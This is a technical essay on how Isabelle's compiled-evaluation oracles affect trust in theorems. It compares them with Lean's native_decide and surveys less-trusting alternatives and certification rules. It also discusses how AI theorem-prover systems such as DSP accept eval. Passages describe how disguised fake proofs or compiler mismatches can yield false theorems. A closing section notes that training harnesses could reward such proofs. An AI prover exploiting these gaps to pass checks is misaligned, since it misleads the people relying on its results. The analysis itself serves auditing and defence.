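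Wenzel closed the gap in August 2019, announcing in *oracle/thm dependencies for class instantiations* (Makarius 2019) that Isabelle now also records dependencies on oracles through type-class reasoning. Whenever an inference replaces a type variable with a type, the kernel tracks the class memberships this requires and later resolves them with a small proof, so their dependencies are recorded too. This made Isabelle 2% to 10% slower. The announcement included a test file that uses sorry to declare two types members of a class, once directly and once through a lemma, and applies thm_oracles to theorems that follow.

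Wenzel traced the unfinished work back to 1994, when he added type-class inferences, and to 1996, when Paulson added oracles. He wrote that the developers could "officially claim that oracles are tracked by the inference kernel" only after the repair. Isabelle2020 was the first release after the repair. An audit with an older version can miss uses of eval, normalization and sorry in the proof of a class instance.

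Besides type classes, the 2015 warning mentioned proofs that a new type is non-empty, which Isabelle's logic assumes of every type, and proofs that a recursion terminates. The 2019 announcement covers class relations and type instances but not these other proofs. An auditor who needs to be certain can put sorry in such a proof, as in Wenzel's test, and see whether thm_oracles reports it.

### When the list of oracles is empty

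An empty list means Isabelle recorded no oracle calls. The theorem can still be wrong for other reasons, some of which affect anyone who uses the list as a test.

The thm_oracles command does not list axioms, so a user who postulates a false axiom and derives a theorem from it by ordinary steps gets an empty list. Nemouchi and colleagues count 11 axioms in the foundation of Isabelle/HOL, from which the library derives everything else. They also note that the distribution's source folder contains example theories with axioms of their own, and advise evaluators to check that a project imports none of them.

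The oracle record does not show circular definitions either. In September 2015, Ramana Kumar told the mailing list that he had shown his colleagues a proof of False in Isabelle2015 without warnings, axiomatization or oracles. He used a variant of the overloading example by Kunčar and Popescu. In the same discussion, Nipkow mentioned experiments by Kunčar showing that neither the distribution nor the Archive of Formal Proofs contained such a circularity.

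The most difficult problem is ML code inside a theory file. The type thm protects the kernel from ordinary ML programs, but a theory can also change how Isabelle reads commands and displays results. In the 2015 discussion, Tjark Weber argued that one therefore cannot trust what Isabelle appears to do while processing someone else's theory. He wrote that if a stranger supplies a theory and claims that it proves Fermat's Last Theorem, no machine could decide whether the claim is right. Wenzel replied in effect that Isabelle/ML was already safer than the ML environments of most other provers, but conceded that it could do more to isolate user code from the underlying system.

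This hardly matters for honest authors, and thm_oracles reliably shows them whether a proof relies on evaluation. Against a hostile theory file, the command is useful only if the file's contents are also restricted. Certification bodies face this problem, because the company that writes the proof also wants the certificate.

### Rules for security certification

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. A developer supplies the product and evidence about it, and an evaluator checks the evidence. At the upper levels, EAL5 to EAL7, the standard requires semiformal or formal models of the design, which developers can write and verify in Isabelle, among other tools. In their report, Nemouchi and colleagues, three of them at the Université Paris-Sud and one at the defence company Thales, tell evaluators what to look for.

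They distinguish four ways in which Isabelle might wrongly accept a theorem such as "This operating system is secure". The logic or the added axioms might be inconsistent, the kernel might contain a mistake, the packages that process definitions might contain one, or someone might disguise a fake proof. They consider the risk from the logic, the kernel and the standard definition commands very small. But Isabelle is so configurable that in a very large development they regard disguised proofs as a risk that evaluators cannot neglect, and most of their rules address it:

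- **Axioms.** Evaluators should accept only definitions made with Isabelle's safe commands, and ban axiomatization from the theories under evaluation.
- **Skipped proofs.** No sorry or equivalent may remain, and the evaluator should check whether quick_and_dirty is on.
- **Oracles.** Certified proofs should avoid calls to oracles.
- **ML.** Evaluators should restrict or ban ML code. If they accept any, someone with expertise in Isabelle's implementation may have to confirm that it creates no axioms, registers no oracles and defines no disguised version of sorry.
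- **Final check.** Evaluators may explore the theories in the graphical editor, but should run the final check as a build, because the display software is far from the kernel and can contain errors of its own.

Nemouchi and colleagues judge external provers by how Isabelle uses their answers. They approve of sledgehammer, which asks such provers for help, because it only suggests proofs that the kernel then checks. They also approve of the method smt, which calls a solver such as Z3 and reconstructs its proof inside Isabelle. Sascha Böhme's work on this reconstruction revealed errors in Z3, which they describe as perhaps the most tested system of its kind. Integrations that rely on an oracle would have let such errors through, and Nemouchi and colleagues advise evaluators to rule out these integrations.

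Taken literally, the rule on oracles excludes eval and normalization, so a certified proof may use only code_simp. Under the report's closing checklist, evaluators must rule out oracle declarations, and most of the conditions are described as syntactic checks. But the oracles behind eval and normalization are declared in the Isabelle distribution, so a project can use both methods without declaring an oracle itself, and a search of its files for declarations would find nothing. An evaluator also has to search for the method names or, better, run thm_oracles on the main theorems, which became possible four years after the report.

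Nemouchi and colleagues encourage evaluators to run definitions with the `value` command, for example to check that a sorting function sorts [1, 7, 3]. The generated program only helps them understand a definition, and no theorem depends on it. They write that the code generator has held up over time but "enjoys not quite the same level of trust" as Isabelle's proof facilities.

The Flyspeck enumeration would break at least two of these rules, since it relies on eval's oracle and uses ML to import its archive of graphs. Yet it is a respected entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, which does not accept sorry in submissions but plainly accepts compiled evaluation. The archive can reasonably be less strict than a certification body. Its contributors rarely have a motive to deceive, referees look at the work, and anyone can read the sources and rerun the proofs. A certification body must allow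 for a contractor who would gain from a fake proof, and giving up some computations is a small loss if it removes one place to hide it.

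## Can the same results be had with less trust?

The same results can be had with less trust when the computation is small or the answer is easy to check. In current Isabelle releases, an author can either rewrite with code_simp or simp, or use compiled code only to find an answer that the kernel then checks. Three other approaches exist as research software or in other provers: a verified compiler, a fast evaluator inside the kernel, and a verified checker for finished proofs. None of them yet replaces eval for a large exhaustive search in Isabelle.

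### Rewriting instead of compiling

Changing "by eval" to "by code_simp" reduces the trusted base to that of an ordinary Isabelle proof.

Getting the same results with less trust takes more time. In *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2025) timed the engine behind code_simp on four small programs. It took 14 seconds to compute the factorial of 256, 202 seconds for 512, and 41 minutes for 1,024. Another program reversed a list a thousand times. Doubling the list from 1,024 to 2,048 elements doubles the work, but the time rose from 172 to 791 seconds. A slowdown measured on a small input can therefore badly understate the slowdown on a large one.

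At each step, a rewriting engine finds a matching equation, fills in its variables and rebuilds the term around the replaced part. Even a single addition takes several steps.

Isabelle's developers don't expect much of code_simp. Eberl (2020), in *A suggestion*, called it unfeasible in most cases because it is often several orders of magnitude slower than eval. He wondered whether nobody had optimised it well or whether the bottleneck was unavoidable. Haftmann (2020) replied in *A suggestion* that code_simp has no proper counterpart for abstract data types, such as the rational numbers with their condition on common factors, and that he would no longer consider it "a serious business".

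The thread began with a proposal that try0, a command that tries a list of standard methods on a goal, should also try eval. Eberl quotes a wary reply from Jasmin Blanchette, who remembered a bug from a few years earlier that made eval succeed on every goal, even False, but could not find it in the NEWS file. If he remembered correctly, this bug was much worse than the bit shift error, although users would notice such a bug much sooner.

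People still use code_simp, but it can slow down after a change that helps eval, because most users choose code equations to make compiled programs fast. In the summer of 2025, Haftmann looked into an AFP development that uses code_simp to unfold all the operations in a goal, and which had become slower after he reorganised some code equations (*Slowdown of AFP/SC_DOM_Components due to changes in "code-only operations"*, 2025). In a similar case, described in *Noteble slowdown of AFP/Native_Word*, he found that the simplifier was converting numbers with an equation meant for compiled programs, although three better ones were available. He did not know why.

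An author who knows which few equations a goal needs can avoid this problem by giving them to simp directly. This takes more thought than calling eval, but very little for a goal like 42/12 = 7/2.

### Using the computation as a hint

Compiled code can also find an answer without being trusted to be right. The kernel then checks a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to verify.

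Haftmann's manual does this for division. His example divides a number of more than forty digits by 7, but a smaller one works the same way. To evaluate 8,638 div 7, where div is whole-number division, compiled ML code computes the quotient 1,234. No oracle asserts this result. The proof procedure inserts it into a lemma that Haftmann proved beforehand, and the simplifier multiplies out the product:

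```
lemma, for positive r and s:    (r * s) div s = r
with r = 1234 and s = 7:        (1234 * 7) div 7 = 1234
after multiplying:              8638 div 7 = 1234
```

Suppose a fault in the compiled code gave 1,235 instead. The same steps would prove 8,645 div 7 = 1,235, which is true but does not match the original term. The procedure would fail to prove the goal rather than produce a false theorem. Haftmann calls the computed value a "mere hint", and the final theorem carries no oracle tag.

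This removes everything that eval adds to the trusted base, including the adaptations, and it works in current releases. However, the user has to find a suitable lemma and write ML code around it. Haftmann's version covers only positive numbers and divisions without a remainder. Allowing remainders would require another lemma, that a div s = q whenever a = q · s + r and 0 ≤ r < s.

Certificates work best when an answer is hard to find and easy to check. A program may search for a long time to find that 8,051 = 83 · 97, but the kernel can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, a satisfiability solver may try millions of combinations of truth values for a formula's variables to find one that makes the formula true, but the kernel only has to evaluate the formula once with those values.

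Some claims that seem to require an exhaustive search have short certificates. To show that p is prime, one can give a number a such that aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, but a^((p − 1)/q) does not for any prime factor q of p − 1. For p = 7, a = 3 works, since 3⁶ leaves remainder 1 but 3³ and 3² leave 6 and 2. For a forty-digit prime, the check takes a few hundred multiplications for each power, plus certificates for the prime factors of p − 1, whereas trial division would have to test an impractically large number of candidates.

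Most exhaustive searches have no such shortcut. One example is the enumeration of tame graphs, for which *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) relies on Isabelle's compiled evaluation. The stored archive lists the graphs, but proving that the enumeration produces no others requires going through all the cases. A solver that finds no solution can sometimes record its reasoning for the kernel to check, as in the reconstruction of Z3's proofs, though this record may be as long as the search itself.

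One can still split a search into pieces that a kernel can handle. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) does this outside Isabelle, for the conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if the square of each of its prime factors also divides it. A single kernel computation failed before it reached 10⁹. Proving one general theorem about ranges of numbers allowed the kernel to check thousands of small ranges instead, none of which needed more than 7.9 gigabytes of memory. At first, repeated tests of whether the same numbers were squarefree took most of the time. Storing the results in one kernel-verified table made the whole check 23.8 times as fast, and reaching 10¹⁴ took about 30 hours of processor time.

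That kernel evaluates expressions itself and Isabelle's does not, so the same check would be much slower with code_simp. But splitting the check should help code_simp too, because its running time can grow faster than the amount of work.

Sometimes even checking the certificate takes too long. *Dandelion* (2022) certifies approximations of functions such as sine in HOL4, a relative of Isabelle/HOL that also follows the LCF design. Its slowest step uses Sturm sequences to count the roots of a polynomial. The fractions in these sequences grew so large that a single multiplication inside the logic took up to six hours. *Dandelion* solves this by moving the check into a compiled program and proving the program correct.

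### A verified compiler

Dandelion used CakeML, a language in the ML family whose compiler has a machine-checked correctness proof. HOL4 has a tool that translates HOL4 functions into CakeML and proves that each translation agrees with the original.

In 2018, Lars Hupel and Tobias Nipkow built a tool that translates Isabelle/HOL to CakeML. It first replaces type classes with dictionaries, a step for which Isabelle's code generator has only a proof on paper. Hupel and Nipkow's tool performs this step inside the logic and proves a theorem for each function that the versions with and without type classes are equal.

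The tool then turns the program into data. No theorem can describe the output of Isabelle's own code generator, because that output is only text. Hupel and Nipkow define a datatype whose values represent terms, which is called a deep embedding. In simplified notation, the second equation for rev becomes a pair of such values, where $ stands for function application:

```
left:   rev $ (Cons $ x $ xs)
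right:  append $ (rev $ xs) $ (Cons $ x $ Nil)
```

For each function, the tool proves that these rules compute what the original function computes. The tool is written in ML, but nobody has to trust it, because its results are theorems.

The remaining steps are functions in Isabelle/HOL that transform this data. They give names to bound variables, combine the equations for a function into one case expression, put the cases in a fixed order, and produce a CakeML syntax tree. Hupel and Nipkow proved once, for all programs that meet certain conditions, that these steps are partially correct, which is the guarantee a method like eval needs. If the compiled form of a term t evaluates to a value in CakeML, the original rules also rewrite t to a corresponding value. When the value contains no functions, the two values differ only in the names of their constructors.

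The translation and the printing of target-language text no longer have to be trusted. Neither do adaptations, because the compiler produces no built-in operators apart from function application. For the same reason, the compiler did not yet support CakeML's native integers, so computing with large numbers would be slow. Hupel and Nipkow tried the compiler on sorting functions, Huffman coding and several kinds of search trees and heaps. They had to modify some definitions slightly, because the compiler does not accept functions with unspecified cases, and some of its proofs ran too slowly.

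The proof in Isabelle ends at the syntax tree. The proof that CakeML's compiler turns this tree into correct machine code was done in HOL4, so anyone who relies on the whole route has to trust both provers. They also have to trust Lem, which exported CakeML's formal definition to each prover, and accept that the two exported versions agree. Connecting the two proofs remained future work in 2018.

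Some assumptions lie outside both proofs. Typical ones, according to *Interactive Theorem Proving and Program Verification* (Buiras and Palmskog, 2020), are that nothing else modifies the program's memory and that any external procedures it calls behave properly. The compiler theorem also allows a program to stop early if it runs out of memory, which is harmless here.

Hupel and Nipkow's compiler does not change eval, which still uses Isabelle's code generator and Poly/ML. If a CakeML program run outside Isabelle printed True, Isabelle would still need an oracle to turn that answer into a theorem, but the theorem would depend on far less unverified software.

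Isabelle could avoid the external program only if it ran on a verified system that can compile new code while running. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues added this ability to CakeML in *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023) to support LCF-style provers. At the time, it worked only on x64 Linux. They had not verified the operations that make new code safe to execute, such as clearing the processor's instruction cache.

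### Fast computation inside the kernel

HOL4's EVAL command, despite its name, resembles code_simp rather than Isabelle's eval. Bruno Barras wrote it and made it efficient by changing HOL4's kernel, mainly the way the kernel represents variables and substitutes terms for them. Each step of EVAL is still an ordinary kernel inference.

Abrahamsson and colleagues ran the same four programs in HOL4, HOL Light, Isabelle and Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. The table gives the times for the largest inputs they tried with code_simp's engine.

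| Program | Candle | HOL4 EVAL | HOL Light | code_simp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial of 1,024 | under 0.001 s | 127 s | 17.6 s | 2,451 s |
| Primes up to 2,048 | 0.009 s | 24.2 s | 83.4 s | 132 s |
| Reversing a list of 2,048 numbers 1,000 times | 0.1 s | 9.5 s | 4,203 s | 791 s |
| Game of Life, 1,000 steps on a 100-by-100 grid | 8.0 s | 568 s | 14,623 s | 1,466 s |

EVAL was about 3 to 83 times as fast as code_simp, although both compute entirely by kernel inferences. At least some of code_simp's slowness must therefore be avoidable, which partly answers Eberl's question. But EVAL took more than nine minutes to simulate the Game of Life, which Candle did in eight seconds.

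Candle is so much faster because it does not carry out the inferences. The first version of its compute function could only add. Given 3 + 5, it converted both numerals to ordinary integers, added them outside the logic and returned the theorem 3 + 5 = 8. Abrahamsson and colleagues justified this by proving that the inference rules could derive the corresponding equation for any two numbers. The kernel never constructs the derivation, because the proof guarantees that one exists. A user might have defined + to mean something else, so the function also requires theorems showing that + satisfies the expected equations.

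The current version handles recursive functions, with code equations that the user supplies as theorems. Its data consists of natural numbers and arbitrarily nested pairs. Lists and truth values must be encoded in this form, and Abrahamsson and colleagues wrote a tool for HOL4 that encodes them automatically and proves the encoding correct. Because all values have the same type, the function cannot confuse two constants that differ only in a hidden type, as Isabelle's normalization did. But it cannot represent most functions as data, so the tool replaces a call that applies a function to every element of a list with a copy of the code specialised for that function.

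Candle's guarantee extends to its machine code. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* reports a proof, checked in HOL4, that every fact the compiled prover exports is valid in higher-order logic. The main things users must still trust are HOL4, the hardware and the operating system.

HOL4 itself has a copy of the compute function with minor changes. The copy is written in Standard ML and has no soundness proof of its own, so users have to trust that the changes did not make it unsound. With it, HOL4 ran CakeML's type inference inside the logic in under a second, instead of about two hours with EVAL. Preparing the functions for this took less than two minutes. Compiling the CakeML compiler for x64 processors inside the logic took about 45 minutes instead of 14.5 hours.

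At these speeds, exhaustive checks are realistic without an unverified code generator, but so far only in Candle and HOL4. Isabelle's kernel has no such function, and Candle's proof would not carry over directly, because Isabelle builds higher-order logic on top of Pure and has type classes in its kernel. Of the approaches covered here, a port to Isabelle looks like the best replacement for eval, but it would require extending a kernel whose developers have kept computation out of it.

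### Checking the finished proof again

The last approach addresses trust in the kernel. Isabelle can record a proof term, a complete account of the inference rules used to derive a theorem. Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf defined Isabelle's basic logic, Pure, in Isabelle/HOL, wrote a checker for proof terms and proved that it accepts only statements derivable in that logic. They also modified Isabelle to call the checker after every new named theorem.

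The checker cannot confirm results from eval or normalization. Their proof terms record only that the result came from an oracle, so there is no derivation to check, and the software that passes proofs to the checker rejects oracles. A proof by code_simp has a complete derivation, so the checker can in principle confirm it independently of the kernel's code. That code uses several processor threads at once, which has led to a soundness problem in the past.

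Some trust remains even then. The checker was verified in Isabelle itself, and about 150 lines of unverified ML translate Isabelle's data for it. It runs as SML produced by Isabelle's code generator, so it depends on the same unverified translation as eval. It also does not check that definitions follow the rules, so it would miss circular overloading like the 2015 example.

Speed is the main obstacle. Checking 55,000 lines of set theory took 12 minutes, but 29,000 lines from the beginning of the Isabelle/HOL library took 110 minutes. Type classes accounted for much of the difference. The checker could not yet handle the whole library, let alone a large application.

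Long computations would add to the difficulty, because the proof term must record every rewriting step. Makarius (2012), in *HOL-Proofs slow*, found that just two calls of code_simp had slowed down the version of Isabelle/HOL that stores full proof terms. After a first attempted fix, a full build still took 25 minutes instead of the usual 16 and a half. Haftmann (2012), in *HOL-Proofs slow*, then replaced both calls with more elementary proofs.

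## Is this the same gap as Lean's native_decide?

The gap is largely the same. Lean's native_decide is a tactic, Lean's word for a proof method. Like eval, it runs compiled code on a yes-or-no question and accepts the answer without a derivation. The two differ in the amount of software that can corrupt the answer and in how easily a reader notices that a theorem depends on such an answer.

### What native_decide does

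In Lean, a proof is an expression in a typed language, and the kernel checks that this expression has the type corresponding to the statement. The check often involves computing with definitions, so Lean's kernel, unlike Isabelle's, contains an evaluator.

For many statements `p`, Lean's libraries have a decision procedure, which is a program that returns true or false together with a proof that the answer is right. For "97 is prime", the program could try the possible divisors. In Lean, `decide p` is the Boolean expression that runs this program. A library theorem derives `p` from `decide p = true`, so it is enough to establish that equation.

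According to the documentation of Lean, the function behind native_decide takes a Boolean expression without free variables, compiles it and runs it. If the result is true, Lean adds the equation as an axiom:

```
axiom:    decide p = true         (from running the program)
theorem:  decide p = true  →  p   (proved in Lean's library)
result:   p
```

If the program returns false, Lean adds no axiom. As with eval, a user who wants to refute p has to state its negation as a new goal.

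Lean adopted this design in version 4.29.0, released on 27 March 2026. Up to version 4.28.0, the kernel itself called the compiler while checking a proof, and a general axiom named Lean.ofReduceBool let it use the answer. In February, Breitner announced in *Heads up* (2026) that the tactic would run the program instead and assert the result. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) describes the change as one axiom per native computation. This brought native_decide much closer to an Isabelle oracle, because code outside the kernel now computes the answer and the kernel only records the assertion.

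The command #print axioms lists the axioms on which a theorem depends. Breitner shows its output for a proof by bv_decide, a tactic for binary words that also runs compiled code:

```
old:  propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
      Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler
new:  propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
      bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5
```

The first three are standard axioms of Lean's logic. An audit script that searches only for Lean.trustCompiler finds nothing in a proof made with a current version. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives a safer test, which is to accept a theorem only if the list contains no axioms beyond those three.

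### eval and native_decide side by side

| | eval | native_decide |
|---|---|---|
| What runs | The goal, which must have no free variables | The expression decide p, which must have no free variables |
| Source of the program | Code equations, which are theorems | Function definitions |
| Software that compiles and runs it | Isabelle's code generator, then Poly/ML | Lean's compiler and run-time system |
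| Replacing a function with proof | Another code equation | The attribute csimp |
| Replacing a function without proof | An adaptation (code_printing) | The attributes implemented_by and extern |
| What the prover accepts | An oracle's theorem that the goal equals a trivially true proposition | An axiom that decide p equals true |
| Result of an audit | thm_oracles lists holds_by_evaluation | #print axioms lists one axiom per computation |

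The unproved replacements are the most dangerous part of both systems. In Lean, implemented_by makes the compiler replace a function in the logic with a different Lean function, and extern makes it use a function from another language, such as C. Mario Carneiro, who develops an independent checker for Lean, wrote in the thread *Type theory of lean 4* (Cheval, 2022) that implemented_by has "all the ease of use and power of an added axiom". Haftmann describes Isabelle's adaptations in almost the same way.

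Haftmann and Carneiro also agree about what must still be trusted without such replacements. Haftmann writes that the other ways of configuring the code generator are safe for anyone who trusts the generator itself. Carneiro says that Lean's compiler would then be a bounded piece of software, which people could audit once, whatever program it was compiling.

Proved replacements have the same loophole in both systems. In Isabelle, a theorem proved by eval can rely on a code equation proved with sorry and still lack the tag for sorry. Carneiro warned in 2022 that a csimp lemma proved with sorry might similarly not show up in a Lean audit. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) posted a short file in which a false replacement applied only temporarily. Afterwards, the definitions looked normal and the audit listed only the general axiom. Earlier in the thread, he had called this way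 of tracking axioms nearly useless for judging trust, except for checking that the axiom is absent.

The 2026 design improves on this for honest users, since the name of each axiom shows which tactic produced it and its statement shows what Lean computed. But that statement is still only an equation with true on one side, and it does not list the replacements the compiler used, just as the tag for eval does not list adaptations.

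Lean and Isabelle also start compiling from different places. Isabelle's code generator starts from theorems, so the kernel has checked everything up to the translation. Lean makes the kernel's version of a function and the compiled version separately, from a common earlier form that it does not keep. Carneiro explained in *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025) that Lean's stored files therefore lack information needed to compare the two. He also said that Lean would not get a verified compiler like CakeML's, whereas Hupel and Nipkow have built a research version for Isabelle.

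### A slice of a string

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that a released version of Lean accepted. It relied on `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that returns part of a string (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*).

Lean's strings have two forms. The Lean Language Reference describes a logical model, in which a string is an array of bytes, and a separate run-time representation with optimized operations. The two disagreed when someone asked for a one-byte slice at an astronomically large position, far beyond the end of the string:

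```
by the definition:     slice = ""
by the compiled code:  slice = the whole string
```

Lean's ordinary evaluator proved the first equation and native_decide proved the second. The two equations together imply that the empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review procedure. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory-safety problem about three hours after the report. They corrected the remaining disagreement with the definition five days after the report.

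The kernel worked correctly, unlike in the Collatz case of July 2026. The theorem followed from its axioms, one of which was false. Lean's editor showed the usual blue check marks for a finished proof, but `#print axioms` listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` beside the three standard axioms, so a reader who ran the command could see that the theorem relied on compiled code.

The wrong bit shift in Poly/ML had the same form. In both Isabelle and Lean, a user can prove False if a definition and its compiled version disagree on even one input that the goal can mention.

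Such a mismatch can come from a hand-written replacement or from the compiler. *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, December 2025) describes a faulty replacement for a function that combines the elements of an array. When summing the array [1, 2, 3] with an end position of 5, the definition stopped at the last element and gave 6, but the replacement returned the starting value, 0. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, October 2025) describes a compiler error that made a calculation with 64-bit numbers return 1 instead of 18,446,744,073,709,551,615.

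Isabelle has had both kinds of error too. The bit-shift error came from the compiler, as in Irving's case, and the 2011 error in well-founded recursion came from hand-written code, as in the string and array cases.

### Counterparts of code_simp and normalization

Lean's plain decide is the counterpart of code_simp in terms of trust. It uses the kernel's own evaluator to establish decide p = true, so the theorem needs no extra axiom. By default, decide first evaluates the expression outside the kernel as well, and decide +kernel skips that step.

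However, code_simp constructs a theorem for each rewriting step, whereas Lean's kernel evaluates the expression without deriving each step. Lean's kernel also passes arithmetic on natural numbers to GMP, a library for large integers. Carneiro wrote in Voss's thread that the number of such built-in operations had been growing steadily and that they had caused two soundness bugs. In *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025), Bhavik Mehta posted a contradiction that used decide +kernel and no native code, along with the number of the change that fixed it. So decide avoids the compiler but relies on built-in arithmetic that code_simp does not use.

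code_simp can also handle some goals that decide cannot. Lean's decide often gets stuck on functions defined by well-founded recursion, because evaluating them requires the kernel to evaluate proofs of termination. Mitra (2025) called this impractical and asked for a tactic between decide and native_decide. code_simp uses proved equations, so it does not matter how the user originally defined the function. It also accepts variables, as in rev [a, b, c] = [c, b, a], whereas decide normally rejects a goal that contains them. For such goals, a Lean user would try simp, or rfl, which asks the kernel to evaluate both sides and compare them.

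Lean has no close counterpart to normalization, since it has no tactic that runs compiled code on terms with variables and turns an arbitrary result back into a term. When Lau (2025) asked for a version of rfl that used compiled evaluation, Carneiro replied that reading the result back is difficult because the interpreter has lost the type information. Lean's old mechanism could return Booleans and natural numbers, but Carneiro thought nobody had used the version for numbers. Isabelle's developers built a way to read back whole terms, and the missing types caused the soundness error that they repaired in 2025. Lean avoids that class of error by restricting the result to a single Boolean, as eval does.

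### How comparable are the gaps?

Isabelle's eval has the same structure as Lean's native_decide, but it adds less to what its user already trusts. Poly/ML already compiles Isabelle's kernel, so eval gives that compiler new programs to compile but does not add another compiler. Lean's official kernel is mainly a C++ program, and there are independent checkers in other languages, such as nanoda in Rust. A Lean theorem can therefore be checked without relying on Lean's compiler, unless its proof uses native computation, as native_decide does.

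Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, considered this a large sacrifice. In Cheval's thread, he compared the compiler with GMP, which also has to be trusted. GMP has a clear specification, many people have tested it, and other libraries could replace it. Lean's compiler was new and complicated, with many bugs and no alternative. He wrote that he deeply regretted adding the feature and feared that someone would one day "prove" an important result through a compiler bug.

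Some of this criticism also applies to Isabelle. Poly/ML has far fewer users than the major C++ compilers, and Isabelle depends on it for every theorem. Eval adds less trusted code than native_decide does, partly because ordinary Isabelle proofs already rely on more of it.

Lean also replaces much more code by hand. Its standard library serves a general programming language, so strings, arrays, machine integers, and input and output all have special run-time implementations. When Voss asked whether the current replacements in Lean's core were consistent, Carneiro answered "definitely not" and pointed to the input and output functions. In the logical model of these functions, a program can return to an earlier state of the outside world, which no real program can do. In July 2025, the Lean developer Cameron Zwarich wrote in Rute's thread that he wanted a plan to fix all known bugs of this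 kind, starting with those that reinforcement learning was likely to run into.

Isabelle's Main theory replaces less, mainly a few basic types such as truth values and lists. An eval proof that imports little beyond Main therefore probably has a smaller unproved part than a typical native_decide proof. A single import can remove this advantage, and the move of bit shifts into Main in Isabelle2025-1 reduced it slightly.

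Lean makes reliance on evaluation more visible than Isabelle does. Its users routinely run #print axioms, and Mathlib, its main mathematical library, does not allow native_decide. The Lean Language Reference also warns that external checkers cannot check native computations because they have no access to the compiler. Isabelle users can get similar information from thm_oracles, but the Archive of Formal Proofs accepts eval, and a successful build does not show whether a proof used it. In the 2020 discussion that Eberl took part in, Jasmin Blanchette suggested that if try0 were to propose eval, it should print "(oracle)" beside the name, because many novices learn Isabelle's methods from that command.

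Mathlib's stricter policy has a drawback. Carneiro thought native evaluation was a good way to handle proofs with very large computations, such as that of the four-colour theorem, as long as people were open about what they trusted. Ulrik Buchholtz, also in Cheval's thread, added that it was still far better than C code that a mathematician had written quickly and run once. The same argument supports the Flyspeck enumeration in Isabelle. Even so, Carneiro and de Moura agreed on banning native evaluation from most of Mathlib, and Carneiro would have allowed at most a clearly marked folder for exceptions.

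Rocq (formerly Coq) puts fast evaluation inside its kernel. There, vm_compute runs bytecode, and native_compute compiles terms to OCaml code to test whether they are equal, as Rocq's *Module Nativeconv* documents. Neither adds an axiom or oracle to the theorem, so Rocq's list of assumptions does not show when a proof depends on them. People have found several critical bugs in these evaluators.

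## Do systems that train AI provers on Isabelle allow these methods?

Most systems that train AI provers on Isabelle allow eval and normalization, because their published rules do not forbid them. A widely imitated system from 2022 tries eval automatically. Usually, a proof counts if Isabelle accepts it and its text does not contain words such as sorry. The main papers do not mention checking for oracles, although a system may run checks that its paper does not describe.

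If the harness accepts a false theorem while testing a model, the score is one problem too high, but if this happens during training, the model learns to repeat whatever produced the theorem.

### PISA and Thor

Much of this work uses PISA, the Portal to ISAbelle, which Albert Jiang and three colleagues introduced in 2021. PISA is software that lets another program send proof steps to Isabelle and read back the resulting goals. The name also refers to a collection of proofs for training and testing models, taken from Isabelle's library and the AFP.

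Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Thor*, trained a model with 700 million parameters to predict the next step of a human proof from the proof state. In tests on 3,000 other AFP theorems, the model proposed steps as text, and Isabelle ran each for up to ten seconds. A search continued from the most promising states until it found a proof or reached a limit of 300 model queries or 500 seconds. Letting the model call Sledgehammer by outputting a marker raised the share of theorems proved from 39% to 57%.

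Jiang and colleagues describe the external provers behind Sledgehammer as filters for finding relevant lemmas "rather than trusted oracles", because Isabelle proves the goal again from those lemmas. But the steps the model writes can call any proof method. Since the AFP accepts proofs by eval, the model very probably saw eval in training and could propose it in a test. PISA would then report a closed goal, as it would after a step by auto.

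### Eval on a fixed list

In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), Jiang, Welleck and colleagues went further and built eval into their system, DSP. It starts with an informal proof by a person or a language model. A second model turns this draft into a formal sketch, which states the intermediate steps in Isabelle's language but leaves gaps for their proofs. A program then tries eleven fixed tactics on each gap: eval, four tactics for arithmetic (arith, linarith, presburger and sos), and six that simplify the goal or search for a proof in general ways (simp, blast, force, fastforce, and auto with and without extra algebraic rules).

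Each tactic gets ten seconds. If all of them fail, the program calls Sledgehammer for up to two minutes. The program can therefore run eval on any gap, even if the model's output does not include it. Neither normalization nor code_simp is on the list.

Jiang and colleagues tested DSP on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems at high-school level, split evenly between a validation set and a test set. The eleven tactics made a large difference even without a language model.

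| Method | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| Sledgehammer and the eleven tactics | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| The same, filling gaps in sketches based on human proofs | 42.6% | 39.3% |

A proof counted if Isabelle verified it and it contained neither sorry nor oops, which leave a proof unfinished. Jiang and colleagues write that checking by a proof assistant guarantees correctness. *HybridProver* (2025) similarly says that users need not worry about correctness because the kernel checks the proofs. This assurance is reasonable for a proof by auto, but in a proof by eval the kernel checks only the steps around the oracle's assertion.

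Several later systems, like DSP, have the model leave placeholders for automated provers to fill. *ProofAug* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists LEGO-Prover, Lyra and Subgoal-XL among them, with best scores of 50.0%, 51.2% and 56.1% on the miniF2F test set. All three probably kept eval, since ProofAug still includes it in its own list of tactics, but the paper's comparison doesn't give the tactics each system tried. Sledgehammer would not have added eval, because it finishes proofs with ordinary methods such as metis and smt, as *Decomposing the Enigma* (2023), which describes another system from this period, explains.

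LEGO-Prover also stores lemmas it has proved in a library and offers them to the model in later attempts. If eval ever accepted a false lemma, that lemma could end up in many later proofs whose own text does not contain eval.

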